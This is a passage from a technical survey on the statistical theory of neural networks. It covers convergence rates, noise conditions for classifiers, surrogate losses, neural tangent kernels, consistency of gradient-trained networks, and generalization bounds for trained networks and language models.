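Another solution is to use held-out data. With a million examples, a user could train networks of 20 different sizes on half and use the other half to choose or average them. For bounded outcomes, the optimal extra error from such a choice among M candidates is of order log(M)/n, as in the comparison by Høgsgaard and colleagues. With n = 500,000 held-out examples, that is about 0.000006, far below the n^(−2/3) = 0.0001 that the networks themselves could at best achieve with all million examples. Not knowing the structure is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the theorem implies.

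The theorem also requires a training loss close to the lowest that any network in the class can reach. Let Δ be the expected gap between these two losses. If Δ is larger than about φₙL(log n)², the excess risk is of the same order as Δ, so a poor optimiser prevents the network from achieving the optimal rate. Schmidt-Hieber does not prove that gradient descent makes Δ small. The next section discusses the solutions that gradient descent does reach.

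The constants are unknown too. The proof holds at finite n, but Schmidt-Hieber did not try to keep the constants small, and suggests that large ones may explain why deep learning outperforms other methods only on large samples. In the example with 419 layers, φₙL(log n)² is 8 at a million examples. If prices are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, always predicting zero has a squared error of at most 1, so the bound improves on that only if its constant is below 1/8.

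### The noise condition for classifiers

The labels are −1 and 1, and η(x) is again the probability of label 1. Predicting the less likely label at x raises the error there by |2η(x)−1|. For example, if η(x) = 0.7, predicting −1 is wrong 70% of the time, instead of 30% for predicting 1. Predicting the less likely label therefore raises the error only slightly where η is close to one half.

The Tsybakov noise condition, which is the margin condition used for nearest neighbours, limits how often such inputs occur. With its exponent now called s, it requires that for some constant A and all sufficiently small u,

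$$P\big(|2\eta(X)-1|\le u\big)\le A\,u^{s}.$$

With s = 0, this condition excludes nothing. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, then s = 1. A hard margin corresponds to s = ∞ and means that |2η−1| is always above some fixed δ > 0. Labels may still be noisy under a hard margin, for instance if η is always 0.2 or 0.8.

To see the effect of s, suppose an estimate of η is never off by more than 0.05. Using it can give the wrong label only where |2η−1| is at most 0.1, and a wrong label there raises the probability of error at that point by at most 0.1. The excess risk is therefore at most A × 0.1^(s+1). With A = 1, this bound is 10% for s = 0, 1% for s = 1 and 0.01% for s = 3. Under a hard margin with δ > 0.1, the excess risk is zero.

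### Surrogate losses

Finding the network with the fewest training errors is computationally infeasible in general, so training programs minimise a surrogate loss instead. The network returns a real number f(x), and its sign gives the label. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf(x)), and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−yf(x))).

The excess hinge risk is an upper bound on the excess classification risk. Take an input with probability η of label 1 and an output v between −1 and 1. The expected hinge loss is

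$$\eta(1-v)+(1-\eta)(1+v)=1-(2\eta-1)v.$$

The minimum expected loss is 1 − |2η−1|, reached when v is 1 or −1 with the sign of the more likely label. If v has the wrong sign, the expected loss is at least 1, so it exceeds the minimum by at least |2η−1|, which is exactly how much choosing the wrong label raises the probability of error. Outputs beyond ±1 don't affect the argument, since moving them back to ±1 never raises the expected loss or changes the label.

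For the logistic loss, the general inequality is weaker, bounding the excess classification risk by √2 times the square root of the excess logistic risk. An excess surrogate risk of 0.0001 guarantees a classification error within 0.01 percentage points of the Bayes risk for hinge loss, but only within 1.4 points for logistic loss. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025) explain in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* that the logistic loss makes a network learn the exact value of η, which is more than classification requires.

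They conclude that training with logistic loss may be suboptimal. They guarantee rates of n^(−1/4) for logistic loss and n^(−1/3) for hinge loss, up to logarithmic factors, when the components have smoothness 2 and two inputs and no noise condition is assumed. Both rates are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove that networks trained with logistic loss classify worse. In *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, Kim, Ohn and Kim (2018) also obtained a fast rate for cross-entropy, another name for the logistic loss, when η is close to 0 or 1 for most inputs.

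### The best rate for hinge-trained networks

Zhang and colleagues assume that η is a composition of functions like Schmidt-Hieber's, some of which may also take the maximum of several inputs. If the smooth components have smoothness β ≥ 1 and at most t inputs, the best possible rate for the excess classification risk is

$$n^{-\beta(s+1)/(t+\beta(s+2))}.$$

ReLU networks that minimise the hinge loss reach this rate apart from logarithms. For β = 2, the data needed to halve the excess risk are:

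| Noise exponent s | Components with 2 inputs | Components with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 times as much | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times |
| 1 | 4 times | 95 million times |
| 3 | 2.8 times | 14,000 times |
| 9 | 2.3 times | 69 times |
| ∞ (hard margin) | 2 times | 2 times |

A large noise exponent can therefore offset a large number of input variables. When s is above zero, the rate is slower than the nearest-neighbour rate under a margin condition, because it holds for any distribution of inputs, while the nearest-neighbour rate requires a density bounded away from zero.

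Under a hard margin, Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of order (log n)/n for networks whose width and depth stay fixed as n grows. A fixed size is enough because a smooth η has to cross one half gradually, and under a hard margin no data fall where it crosses. This leaves a gap in which the network can place its decision boundary.

Their result extends earlier ones. Kim and colleagues had proved the same rate for finite s when η itself is smooth, but they required network outputs between −1 and 1, which normal training doesn't enforce. *Smooth function approximation by deep neural networks with general activation functions* (2019) reached the optimal rate with other activation functions, keeping ReLU only in the last layer. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Networks in a Classification Setting* (2022) proved optimal rates under a noise condition in another setting. In Zhang and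 colleagues' theorem for finite s, the network size still depends on β, t and s, the constants are unspecified, and the network must exactly minimise the training loss.

It is less clear whether hinge loss is optimal when the boundary between the classes is smooth but η need not be. For a boundary with smoothness 2 in ten dimensions and a noise exponent of 1, the best possible rate is n^(−4/15), at which halving the excess risk takes 13 times as much data. Kim and colleagues' bound for hinge loss is only n^(−1/6), at which it takes 64 times as much. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary*, trace the gap to boundaries along which the separation between the classes varies, so that the least separated part determines the estimation error and the most separated part determines the approximation error.

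Hu and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate network on each small region and combine the results. This reaches the optimal rate under a local version of the noise condition. However, they analyse networks that minimise the number of training errors, which is infeasible in practice, and leave surrogate losses to future work.

### Rates faster than 1/n

Under a hard margin, an estimate of 2η−1 that is within δ of the truth everywhere always predicts the more likely label. If a network of fixed size can represent such an estimate, the probability that training misses this accuracy can fall exponentially with n. Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, used this idea to prove rates faster than 1/n for networks trained with squared loss and a penalty on the weights. Their bound combines the approximation error, a term from the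 penalty and an exponentially small term. The network grows slowly with n to reduce the approximation error.

This requires a very smooth η. For networks with tanh or sigmoid units and a penalty on the squared weights, the theorem gives a rate faster than 1/n only if η has more than d(6d−1) derivatives, which means more than 22 for two variables and more than 590 for ten. For ReLU networks, the theorem replaces ordinary smoothness with a less familiar condition that also involves the distribution of the inputs. It also assumes that the smallest weights that minimise the training loss stay bounded as n grows.

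If the network can represent 2η−1 exactly, the excess risk falls exponentially with the number of examples. Tepakbong and colleagues give a formula for the exponent, which depends on two unknown constants and on how sensitive the network's output can be to its weights. Their experiments used a small network with two inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. For this network, with weights up to 1, a margin of δ = 1/2, both constants set to about 1 and their upper bound on the sensitivity, the exponential term halves every 2 × 10¹⁹ examples.

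In the experiments, the test error fell much sooner. On two-dimensional toy data, it fell roughly as n^(−0.77) without a hard margin and n^(−1.62) with one. These fits suggest that rates faster than 1/n can occur at ordinary sample sizes, although two artificial data sets are weak evidence about other problems.

The faster rates are consistent with the worst-case rate of 1/n under a hard margin because they describe one distribution at a time, like the exponential rates for thresholds on the whole numbers. The constants in Tepakbong and colleagues' bound depend on the distribution, whereas the 1/n lower bound for the link filter uses a distribution that changes with n, in which one kind of message makes up a share 1/(n+1) of all mail. That lower bound applies here too, because the margin is as wide as possible and η can be perfectly smooth if this kind of message lies far from the others.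 Tepakbong and colleagues also prove lower bounds with exponents that match their upper bounds, but in the worst case the 1/n bound is stronger.

### Confidence intervals

The bounds above don't give usable confidence intervals because their constants are unknown or very large. Asymptotic normality can give usable intervals for some averages. Farrell, Liang and Misra, whose error bounds for networks appear in the first section, used it for quantities such as the average treatment effect.

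Suppose a property website wants to know how much a new kitchen adds to the price of a flat on average. Let D be 1 for flats with a new kitchen and 0 for the rest, let μ(x) be the average price of flats with a new kitchen and description x, and let e(x) be the share of flats with that description that have one. The website trains one network μ̂ to estimate μ and another, ê, to estimate e. It then estimates the average price if every flat had a new kitchen from n other flats:

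$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat\mu(X_i)+\frac{D_i\,(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i))}{\hat e(X_i)}\right].$$

The second term in the brackets corrects errors in μ̂. For fixed networks, the remaining bias is the average of

$$\frac{(\hat\mu(X)-\mu(X))\,(\hat e(X)-e(X))}{\hat e(X)}.$$

The bias can be much smaller than either error because the two errors multiply. If both networks have a root mean squared error of order n^(−1/3), the bias is at most of order n^(−2/3), as long as ê stays away from zero. The sampling error is of order n^(−1/2), so the bias becomes negligible and the central limit theorem gives the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors. A similar calculation for flats without a new kitchen gives the other half of the comparison.

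It is enough for both root mean squared errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). At Stone's rate, this requires β > d/2, or smoothness above 50 for a function of 100 variables. If the functions are compositions with two-input components, smoothness above 1 is enough. Every kind of flat must also have a reasonable chance of having a new kitchen and of not having one. To interpret the result as the kitchen's effect, the website must assume that no unrecorded feature, such as the flat's general condition, influences both whether it has a new kitchen and its price.

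Like the Wald interval for an error rate, this interval has 95% coverage only in the limit. If the bias equals one standard error, the coverage is only 83%. If prices are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, there are 10,000 flats, both networks have a root mean squared error of 0.05, and ê is never below 0.2, the bias could be as large as 0.0125, which is about the size of the standard error. The bias can't be checked directly, because μ and e are unknown.

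An interval for f₀ at a single input is harder to obtain, and the bump argument shows why. In the earlier example with one variable, a slope of at most 1 and 12,000 examples, the data would look much the same whether f₀ was zero everywhere or had a bump 0.05 high at that input. A method with 95% coverage in both cases must therefore include both 0 and 0.05 in its interval more than half the time, even when f₀ is flat. If the user can't bound the slope in advance, the bump can be arbitrarily tall and narrow, so a valid interval at that input has infinite expected length, as with conformal intervals that guarantee coverage at every input.

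## Wide networks trained by gradient descent

The rates in the last section assume a training loss close to the lowest possible, which gradient descent may not reach. If a network is wide enough, theorists can describe the solution that gradient descent finds. In the limit of infinite width, training becomes linear regression on fixed features, which has an exact solution. But the limit rules out learning new features from the data, and the theorems require widths far beyond those of real networks.

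### From random weights to a fixed kernel

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

and draw all its weights independently from a standard normal distribution. The factor 1/√m keeps the size of the random sum about the same for every m.

Suppose training has to change the output by 1. Moving one output weight a_j changes the output by order 1/√m times the movement. But there are m such weights, so if they all move in a helpful direction, each needs to move only about 1/√m. With 10,000 units, each weight moves about 0.01, compared with a typical starting size of 1.

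Since each weight barely moves, a first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀ describes the trained network well:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

*Neural Tangents* (2019), which introduced a software library for infinite networks, calls this the "weight space" view. The expansion is linear in the weights but not in the input x, so training amounts to linear regression with one feature per weight.

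Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, described the same limit through the inner products of these features. The neural tangent kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

In the one-layer network, the kernel is an average over m random units, so by the law of large numbers it tends to a fixed value as m grows. Jacot and colleagues proved that the same holds for deeper networks as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and that the kernel then stays constant over any finite training time. According to *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019), later work extended the result about training to unlimited time for squared loss.

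For ReLU units and one hidden layer, the limit has a simple formula. In the normalisation of Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, two inputs of length 1 at an angle φ have

$$K=\frac{\sin\varphi+2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\pi}.$$

This is 2 for identical inputs, 1.6 at 30 degrees, 0.32 at a right angle and zero for opposite inputs.

Now let u be the vector of the network's outputs on the n training inputs, y the vector of correct answers and H the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Gradient descent with very small steps on half the total squared error gives

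$$\frac{du}{dt}=-H\,(u-y).$$

If H is constant and the outputs start at zero, the prediction for a new input x tends to the kernel regression prediction k(x)ᵀH⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. Anyone who can compute the kernel can therefore find the prediction of the infinitely wide trained network without training a network.

### What the kernel predicts about error

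The equation for u also shows what the network learns first. In an eigendirection of H with eigenvalue λ, the training error shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). With eigenvalues of 400 and 0.5, stopping at t = 0.01 leaves 2% of the error in the first direction and 99.5% in the second. If the signal lies mainly in directions with large eigenvalues and the noise is spread over all directions, stopping early fits most of the signal and little of the noise. Jacot and colleagues give this as a theoretical reason for early stopping. If every eigenvalue is positive, training indefinitely fits every label exactly, including the noise.

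The labels' position relative to the eigenvalues also appears in bounds on test error. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) reports a bound by Cao and Gu of order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

for a network of depth L trained by stochastic gradient descent. If the labels are ±1 and line up with a single eigenvector, the square root is 1/√λ. This is 0.05 for an eigenvalue of 400, but 1.4 for an eigenvalue of 0.5, which makes the bound vacuous. The bound is therefore useful only for labels that the kernel already suits.

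### Features that stay fixed

The kernel of an infinitely wide network depends on the architecture and the starting distribution of the weights but not on the labels. It therefore gives each pair of photographs the same similarity whether the network is trained to sort them by species or by background. In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2019) objects that infinitely wide Bayesian networks cannot learn representations because their kernel is also fixed.

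The one-layer formula shows one drawback of this. It depends only on the angle between inputs, so it weights all directions equally. If a flat's price depends on only one of 100 standardised variables, training can't increase that variable's influence on the kernel, whereas a finite network can learn to rely on it more by increasing the hidden units' weights on it.

Mean-field scaling divides the sum over hidden units by m instead of √m. Changing the output by 1 now requires each of the 10,000 output weights to move by about 1 instead of 0.01. With a suitably larger step size, the weights into the hidden units move by a similar amount, so the features change however wide the network is. In the limit, a probability distribution over hidden units describes the network, and training gradually shifts that distribution. Drews and Kohler (2022), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized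 deep neural network estimate*, report that mean-field theory has led to proofs that training reaches the global minimum, first for two-layer networks and later for deeper ones. These results concern the training loss, not the risk. The limit also has no fixed matrix H, so the simple formula above no longer gives the prediction.

### How wide is wide enough

Arora and colleagues replaced the infinite width with a finite one. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers, they proved that a width of order

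$$\frac{L^6}{\varepsilon^4}\ln\frac L\delta$$

is enough for the starting kernel of two given inputs, of length at most 1, to be within (L+1)ε of its limit with probability at least 1−δ. For an input of length 1 paired with itself, the limit is L+1, so ε is the relative error. With three hidden layers, a 10% error, 95% confidence and an unstated constant of 1, the width is 30 million. At a width of 2,048, which is typical of experiments, the formula allows an error of 110%. The law of large numbers suggests an actual error of order 1/√m, or about 2%, so much of the requirement probably comes from the proof.

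Kernel regression also inverts the whole matrix H, and small errors in its n² entries can add up. A crude way to control them is to keep n(L+1)ε below a tenth of the smallest eigenvalue of H. The required width then grows like n⁴. With 50,000 examples, three layers and a smallest eigenvalue of 1, the width is about 3 × 10²⁹ units per layer. Arora and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide trained network gives nearly the same prediction as kernel regression at any given test point.

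For classification, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, bounded the risk of the trained network directly. They trained the first-layer weights of a one-layer ReLU network with logistic loss and compared the result with an infinitely wide model whose features are fixed. If that model is close to the best possible predictor and has weights of norm at most R, then the following is enough for an excess logistic risk of order ε, treating R and the number of variables as constants:

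- at least 1/ε² examples
- 1/(8ε) steps of gradient descent
- 1/ε⁸ hidden units if the user knows how far to let the weights move, and 1/ε^(40/3) otherwise.

The width scales as n⁴ in the sample size n, or as n^(20/3) if the stopping distance is unknown. An excess classification error of at most 10 percentage points requires ε = 0.005. With all constants equal to 1, that means 40,000 examples, 25 steps and 3 × 10¹⁸ hidden units, or 5 × 10³⁰ units if the stopping distance is unknown. For data that the reference model classifies almost perfectly, R⁸ units are enough, which is at least 65,536 because R is at least 4 by definition.

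Ji and colleagues argue that their bound need not be vacuous. To check this on handwritten digits, they trained linear models on frozen random features until R/√n, the main quantity in the bound, reached about 1/2. The test error was then about 1% for telling 1 from 5 and 8% for telling 3 from 5. But the theorem multiplies R/√n by a factor of order d^(3/2), which is about 22,000 for images with 784 pixels.

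### Measured gaps between networks and their kernels

Experiments are a better guide to how closely real networks follow their kernels, and the match depends heavily on the architecture. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) reviews early measurements. Fully connected networks of width 10,000 agreed well with the limit on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the linearised and ordinary versions of two convolutional networks differed greatly in test performance, even though the networks were six and seven times wider than usual.

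Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact kernel of a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the kernel for an 11-layer network with global average pooling (which averages each feature over the image) reached 77% accuracy. They reported that the corresponding finite networks scored 5 to 6 percentage points higher, even though these were trained without batch normalisation and data augmentation, two standard aids to training. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the kernel's accuracy is about 0.4 points, too small to explain the gap.

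In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a more systematic comparison on CIFAR-10. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. The basic training method was mini-batch gradient descent with squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no regularisation.

| Architecture | Basic training | With changes to training |
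|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | kernel better | averaging several networks closes the gap |
| Convolutional, no pooling | kernel better | weight decay with early stopping adds 10 to 15 points, and the network wins |
| Convolutional, global pooling | network better | averaging several networks widens the lead |

Lee and colleagues tuned a regularisation parameter for every kernel, which gave the kernels some advantage over the basic networks. Even so, a high learning rate, weight decay or early stopping did not make a single fully connected network match its kernel. They attribute that gap mainly to the random starting weights, whose effect survives training at finite width but averages out over several networks. Better image preprocessing brought the pooling kernel to within 1 or 2 points of the network.

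A high learning rate and weight decay also move the weights further than the linear approximation allows. Each improved most networks, typically by about 1 to 2 points. This suggests that leaving the kernel regime helps, though it doesn't prove that better features are the reason. In further support, the kernel for training only the last layer usually beat the neural tangent kernel, so training the lower layers brought no benefit in the infinite-width limit.

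### Consistency of networks that minimise the training loss

The kernel limit keeps n fixed, whereas consistency concerns growing n, with the width a function of n. András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi proved universal consistency for neural classifiers in 1993. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ko and Huo, 2024) describes the result as covering sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, whose width grows more slowly than n/log n. The classifier is the network with the fewest training errors, so the theorem specifies no step size or number of steps. Faragó and Lugosi also proved a rate of n^(−1/4) for a restricted class of smooth functions.

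Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, let both width and depth go to infinity before n does. The trained network then becomes one of three kinds of classifier, depending on the activation function. With ReLU, the kernel value for any two different inputs tends to the same constant, so it no longer reflects the distance between them, and the network gives every input the more common training label. With the activation (x²−1)/√2, the network becomes the one-nearest-neighbour rule, whose limiting error can be nearly twice the Bayes risk. With certain cubic polynomial activations, which depend on the number of variables, the network is consistent. Infinite depth is a poor model of ordinary ReLU networks, since they do better than a majority vote.

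Ko and Huo returned to finite networks, using ReLU networks with a width or depth of at least n and on the order of n nonzero weights, each below an unspecified bound that may grow with n. They state that the exact minimiser of the logistic loss is universally consistent, with probability 1 over the growing sample, even though it classifies every training example correctly. This theorem gives no rate, but another gives nearly optimal rates under conditions on the distribution. Ko and Huo call the minimiser computationally feasible because the logistic loss is convex. However, the loss is convex in the network's output and not in its weights, so its convexity does not show that gradient descent would find the minimiser.

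Ji and colleagues give a reason for caution about fitting noisy labels perfectly. They consider rules on one input variable that fit every training label and, when two neighbouring training points share a label, predict that label throughout the gap between them. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random. Both ends of a gap then have flipped labels 4% of the time, and in those gaps the rule is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. Its excess risk is therefore at least 0.04 × 0.6 = 2.4 percentage points at every sample size. To be consistent in one dimension, Ko and Huo's minimiser would have to reverse its prediction inside most gaps with two flipped ends, although doing so would not lower the training loss. A perfect fit is impossible when the same input recurs with different labels.

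### Consistency of networks that gradient descent produces

Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, proved that gradient descent can reach the global minimum of the training loss in very large sigmoid networks, but that the resulting network does not achieve the optimal convergence rate for smooth functions. Kohler and co-authors therefore limit the training time and the starting weights in later theorems.

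Drews and Kohler proved universal consistency for regression whenever the outcome has a finite second moment. Their networks consist of K small parallel subnetworks with logistic activation, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The final weights start at zero and all others at random. They restrict the initial weights inside the subnetworks to ±20d(ln n)² and add a penalty on the squared final weights. They prove no convergence rate, and none could hold for every distribution. *Analysis of the expected L₂ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) removes the penalty when the inputs are bounded, but needs K to grow faster than n^(r+2) instead of n^r·ln n, where r is the width of each subnetwork, and at least about K^(3/2)(ln n)^(6L+5) gradient descent steps.

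Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, added a rate of convergence. For functions with smoothness β ≥ 1/2, the excess risk is at most a constant times n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε) for any ε > 0, which is nearly Stone's rate. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, extended this result to data sequences in which the influence of the past fades exponentially. The table gives the requirements for two input variables, omitting constants. The last two rows assume smoothness 1, and the second uses the smallest subnetworks allowed.

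| Theorem | Size | Input weights at the start | Step size | Steps | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | n^(20/3) units | standard normal | n^(5/3) | √n | n^(−1/2) if a fixed reference model is exact |
| Drews and Kohler | K above n⁴ ln n | within ±n^τ, τ < 1/3 | K^(−3/2)(ln n)^(−30) | K^(3/2)(ln n)^31 | none |
| Kohler | K above n^4,678 | within ±n^(1/4) ln n | 1/(nK³) | K³/ln n | n^(−1/2+ε) |
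| Kohler and colleagues | K above about n^4,352 | within ±n^(1/4) ln n | 1/(K^(3/2) ln n) | K^(3/2)/ln n | n^(−1/2+ε) |

With 1,000 examples and all constants equal to 1, Drews and Kohler's theorem requires about 7 × 10¹² subnetworks and 2 × 10⁴⁵ steps, while Kohler's theorem requires more than 10^14,034 subnetworks.

These exponents come from the method of proof. In both of the last two theorems, the weights inside the useful subnetworks stay close to their starting values, so training mainly selects among random subnetworks by adjusting the final layer. Some subnetworks must therefore start out almost right by chance. In Kohler's example, each subnetwork has 1,152 weights below the final layer. If one weight starts close enough to a good value with probability n^(−4), all of them do with probability n^(−4,608), and K has to be large enough to compensate for this low probability. Drews and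 Kohler call this "representation guessing". Kohler remarks that the rate would still hold if training changed only the final layer, so the theorem does not show any benefit from learning features. It is also an open problem whether the theorem extends to the compositions of simple functions for which ideal deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

Kohler and colleagues obtain a faster rate when the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d\* < d, with d\* replacing d in the exponent. But the range of the starting weights depends on d\* and on the smoothness, so the user has to know both, whereas the one-neighbour rule adapts to such a surface automatically. The theorem for dependent data assumes that the new case is independent of the training data, so it doesn't strictly cover a forecast of the next value in a time series.

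### Width and sample size growing together

The kernel limit assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but the fully connected networks of Lee and colleagues had 2,048 units per layer and were trained on about 50,000 images. Ariosto (2025), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that width and sample size are usually comparable in practice, and studies a limit in which both grow at a fixed ratio, analogous to the proportional limit for least squares.

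In this limit the predicted error depends on the ratio of sample size to width, which is zero in the kernel limit. Ariosto derives a closed formula for the test error of a regression network with one hidden layer, and an approximate theory for deeper ones. In experiments, Lee and colleagues found that wider networks were usually more accurate, but one type of convolutional network without pooling did best at an intermediate width. All the widths they tried gave more parameters than examples, so this exception was not the double descent seen in least squares.

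Ariosto also connects deep networks in this limit with Student's t-processes. An infinitely wide Bayesian network is a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty at a new input depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. A Student's t-process behaves like a Gaussian process with an unknown overall scale, which the labels help estimate. If the labels vary more than expected, the predicted uncertainty grows everywhere. The data can therefore change the kernel's scale but not the relative similarity it assigns to inputs, which is a much weaker effect than feature learning. The Bayesian theory also averages over a distribution of weights instead of following a run of gradient descent, so its error formula may not hold for a network whose training is stopped early.

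## Error bounds computed for trained networks and language models

The theorems about wide networks require widths and training times that nobody uses. Another kind of non-asymptotic bound applies to a network that is already trained. Its upper limit on the true error is the training error plus a penalty that depends on how many different networks the training could have returned. For large networks, this limit is usually far above 100%. Since 2017, researchers have brought some of these limits below the error of random guessing, mostly by compressing the network.

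### Counting the possible networks

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of one fixed predictor exceeds its error on n examples by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Training picks its predictor after seeing the data, so the inequality does not apply directly. But if the class H is finite, the probability that any member has such a gap is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, |H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds for every h in H at once, with probability at least 1−δ:

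$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here R̂(h) is the training error. The argument is the same as for a team testing 100 filters on the same messages, except that the candidates are now all possible settings of the weights.

Every network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class. A billion 16-bit parameters have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.2 million training examples, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 6,800 percentage points on the gap. The bound falls below 100 points only with more than 5.5 billion labelled examples.

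The penalty is smaller if the network fits its training data perfectly, because the earlier argument for finite classes without noise then limits the error to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) uses a bound of this kind, in which the number of training strings needed grows in proportion to the parameter count. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters would require about 1.1 trillion strings. The paper's main result concerns strings longer than any in training, which an i.i.d. bound does not cover. If the correct answers come from a transformer of limited precision and the strings are uniformly random, an error of at most ε on long enough training strings implies an error below 3ε at every greater length.

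### Shorter descriptions

Suppose a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million examples compresses to 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes. There are 2^400,000 files of that length, so ln|H| is about 277,000. With 95% confidence, the compressed network's true error exceeds its training error by at most 0.34. If its training error is 30%, its true error is therefore at most 64%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time.

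The bound applies to the decompressed network, which may perform worse than the original. The user must also choose the decompression program before seeing the data. Otherwise the program could contain the trained network, and a one-bit file would be enough to select it.

The compressed size of a network isn't known in advance, so the usual bound gives each predictor h a prior weight P(h), chosen independently of the data, with the weights summing to at most 1. Allowing each predictor a failure probability of δP(h) replaces ln|H| in the bound with ln(1/P(h)). In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give more weight to predictors with shorter descriptions, so a network that compresses to C bits has a penalty term of at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. The 2 ln C term is added because the length isn't fixed in advance, and it is only about 26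 for 400,000 bits. The penalty depends on compressed size rather than the number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters gets the same penalty as a small one if both compress to 50 kilobytes.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised predictor. Training returns a probability distribution Q over networks, called the posterior, and the predictor draws a network from Q for each new input. The user again chooses a prior distribution P without looking at the data. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard version, due to David McAllester and Andreas Maurer. For the 0-1 loss it is

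$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}R(h)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof covers all posteriors Q at once. For any function φ, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under P. The proof takes φ to be 2n times the squared gap between true and training error. Because P does not depend on the data, the average of e^φ over both P and the possible training sets is at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^φ under P is then below 2√n/δ with probability at least 1−δ. Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

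If Q puts all its probability on one network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the compression bound. A more spread-out posterior usually has a smaller divergence. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and training moves the mean of each of a billion weights by 1% of that standard deviation. The divergence is 10⁹ × 0.01²/2 = 50,000, and with 1.2 million examples the penalty is 14 percentage points. But the network must still work after random noise changes every weight by about 100 times as much as training did.

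### The first bounds below random guessing

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained a posterior over network weights to minimize the error bound. Their network had 600 hidden units and separated handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. The bound on its error was 16.1%, compared with a measured test error of 3.4% and an error of about 50% for random guessing. In 2019, Wenda Zhou and co-authors applied a compression bound to ImageNet and obtained an error bound of 96.5%, just below the 99.9% error of random guessing.

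Language models raised two further problems. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss has no maximum, so Lotfi and colleagues capped it by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all tokens. The tokens within a document are also not independent, so they treated whole documents as the i.i.d. examples.

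GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, was trained in a compressed form that allowed only a small number of adjustments to its random starting weights. The compressed model's measured loss was 10.53 bits per token, and the bound on its loss was 12.12. Uniform guessing over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives 15.62. The ordinary GPT-2 Small had a measured loss of only 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76. The ordinary model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 20. The compressed model gives it about 1 in 1,500, and its bound guarantees 1 in 4,500.

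The first non-vacuous bound for a language model applied to a compressed model that often wrote ungrammatical text and was of little use. The bounds for larger versions, up to 849 million parameters, were slightly better than for the small one. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this disproves the claim that larger models are simply better at repeating their training data. The result is evidence against that claim for the compressed versions, but not for the ordinary models, because their bounds are vacuous.

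### Tokens as examples

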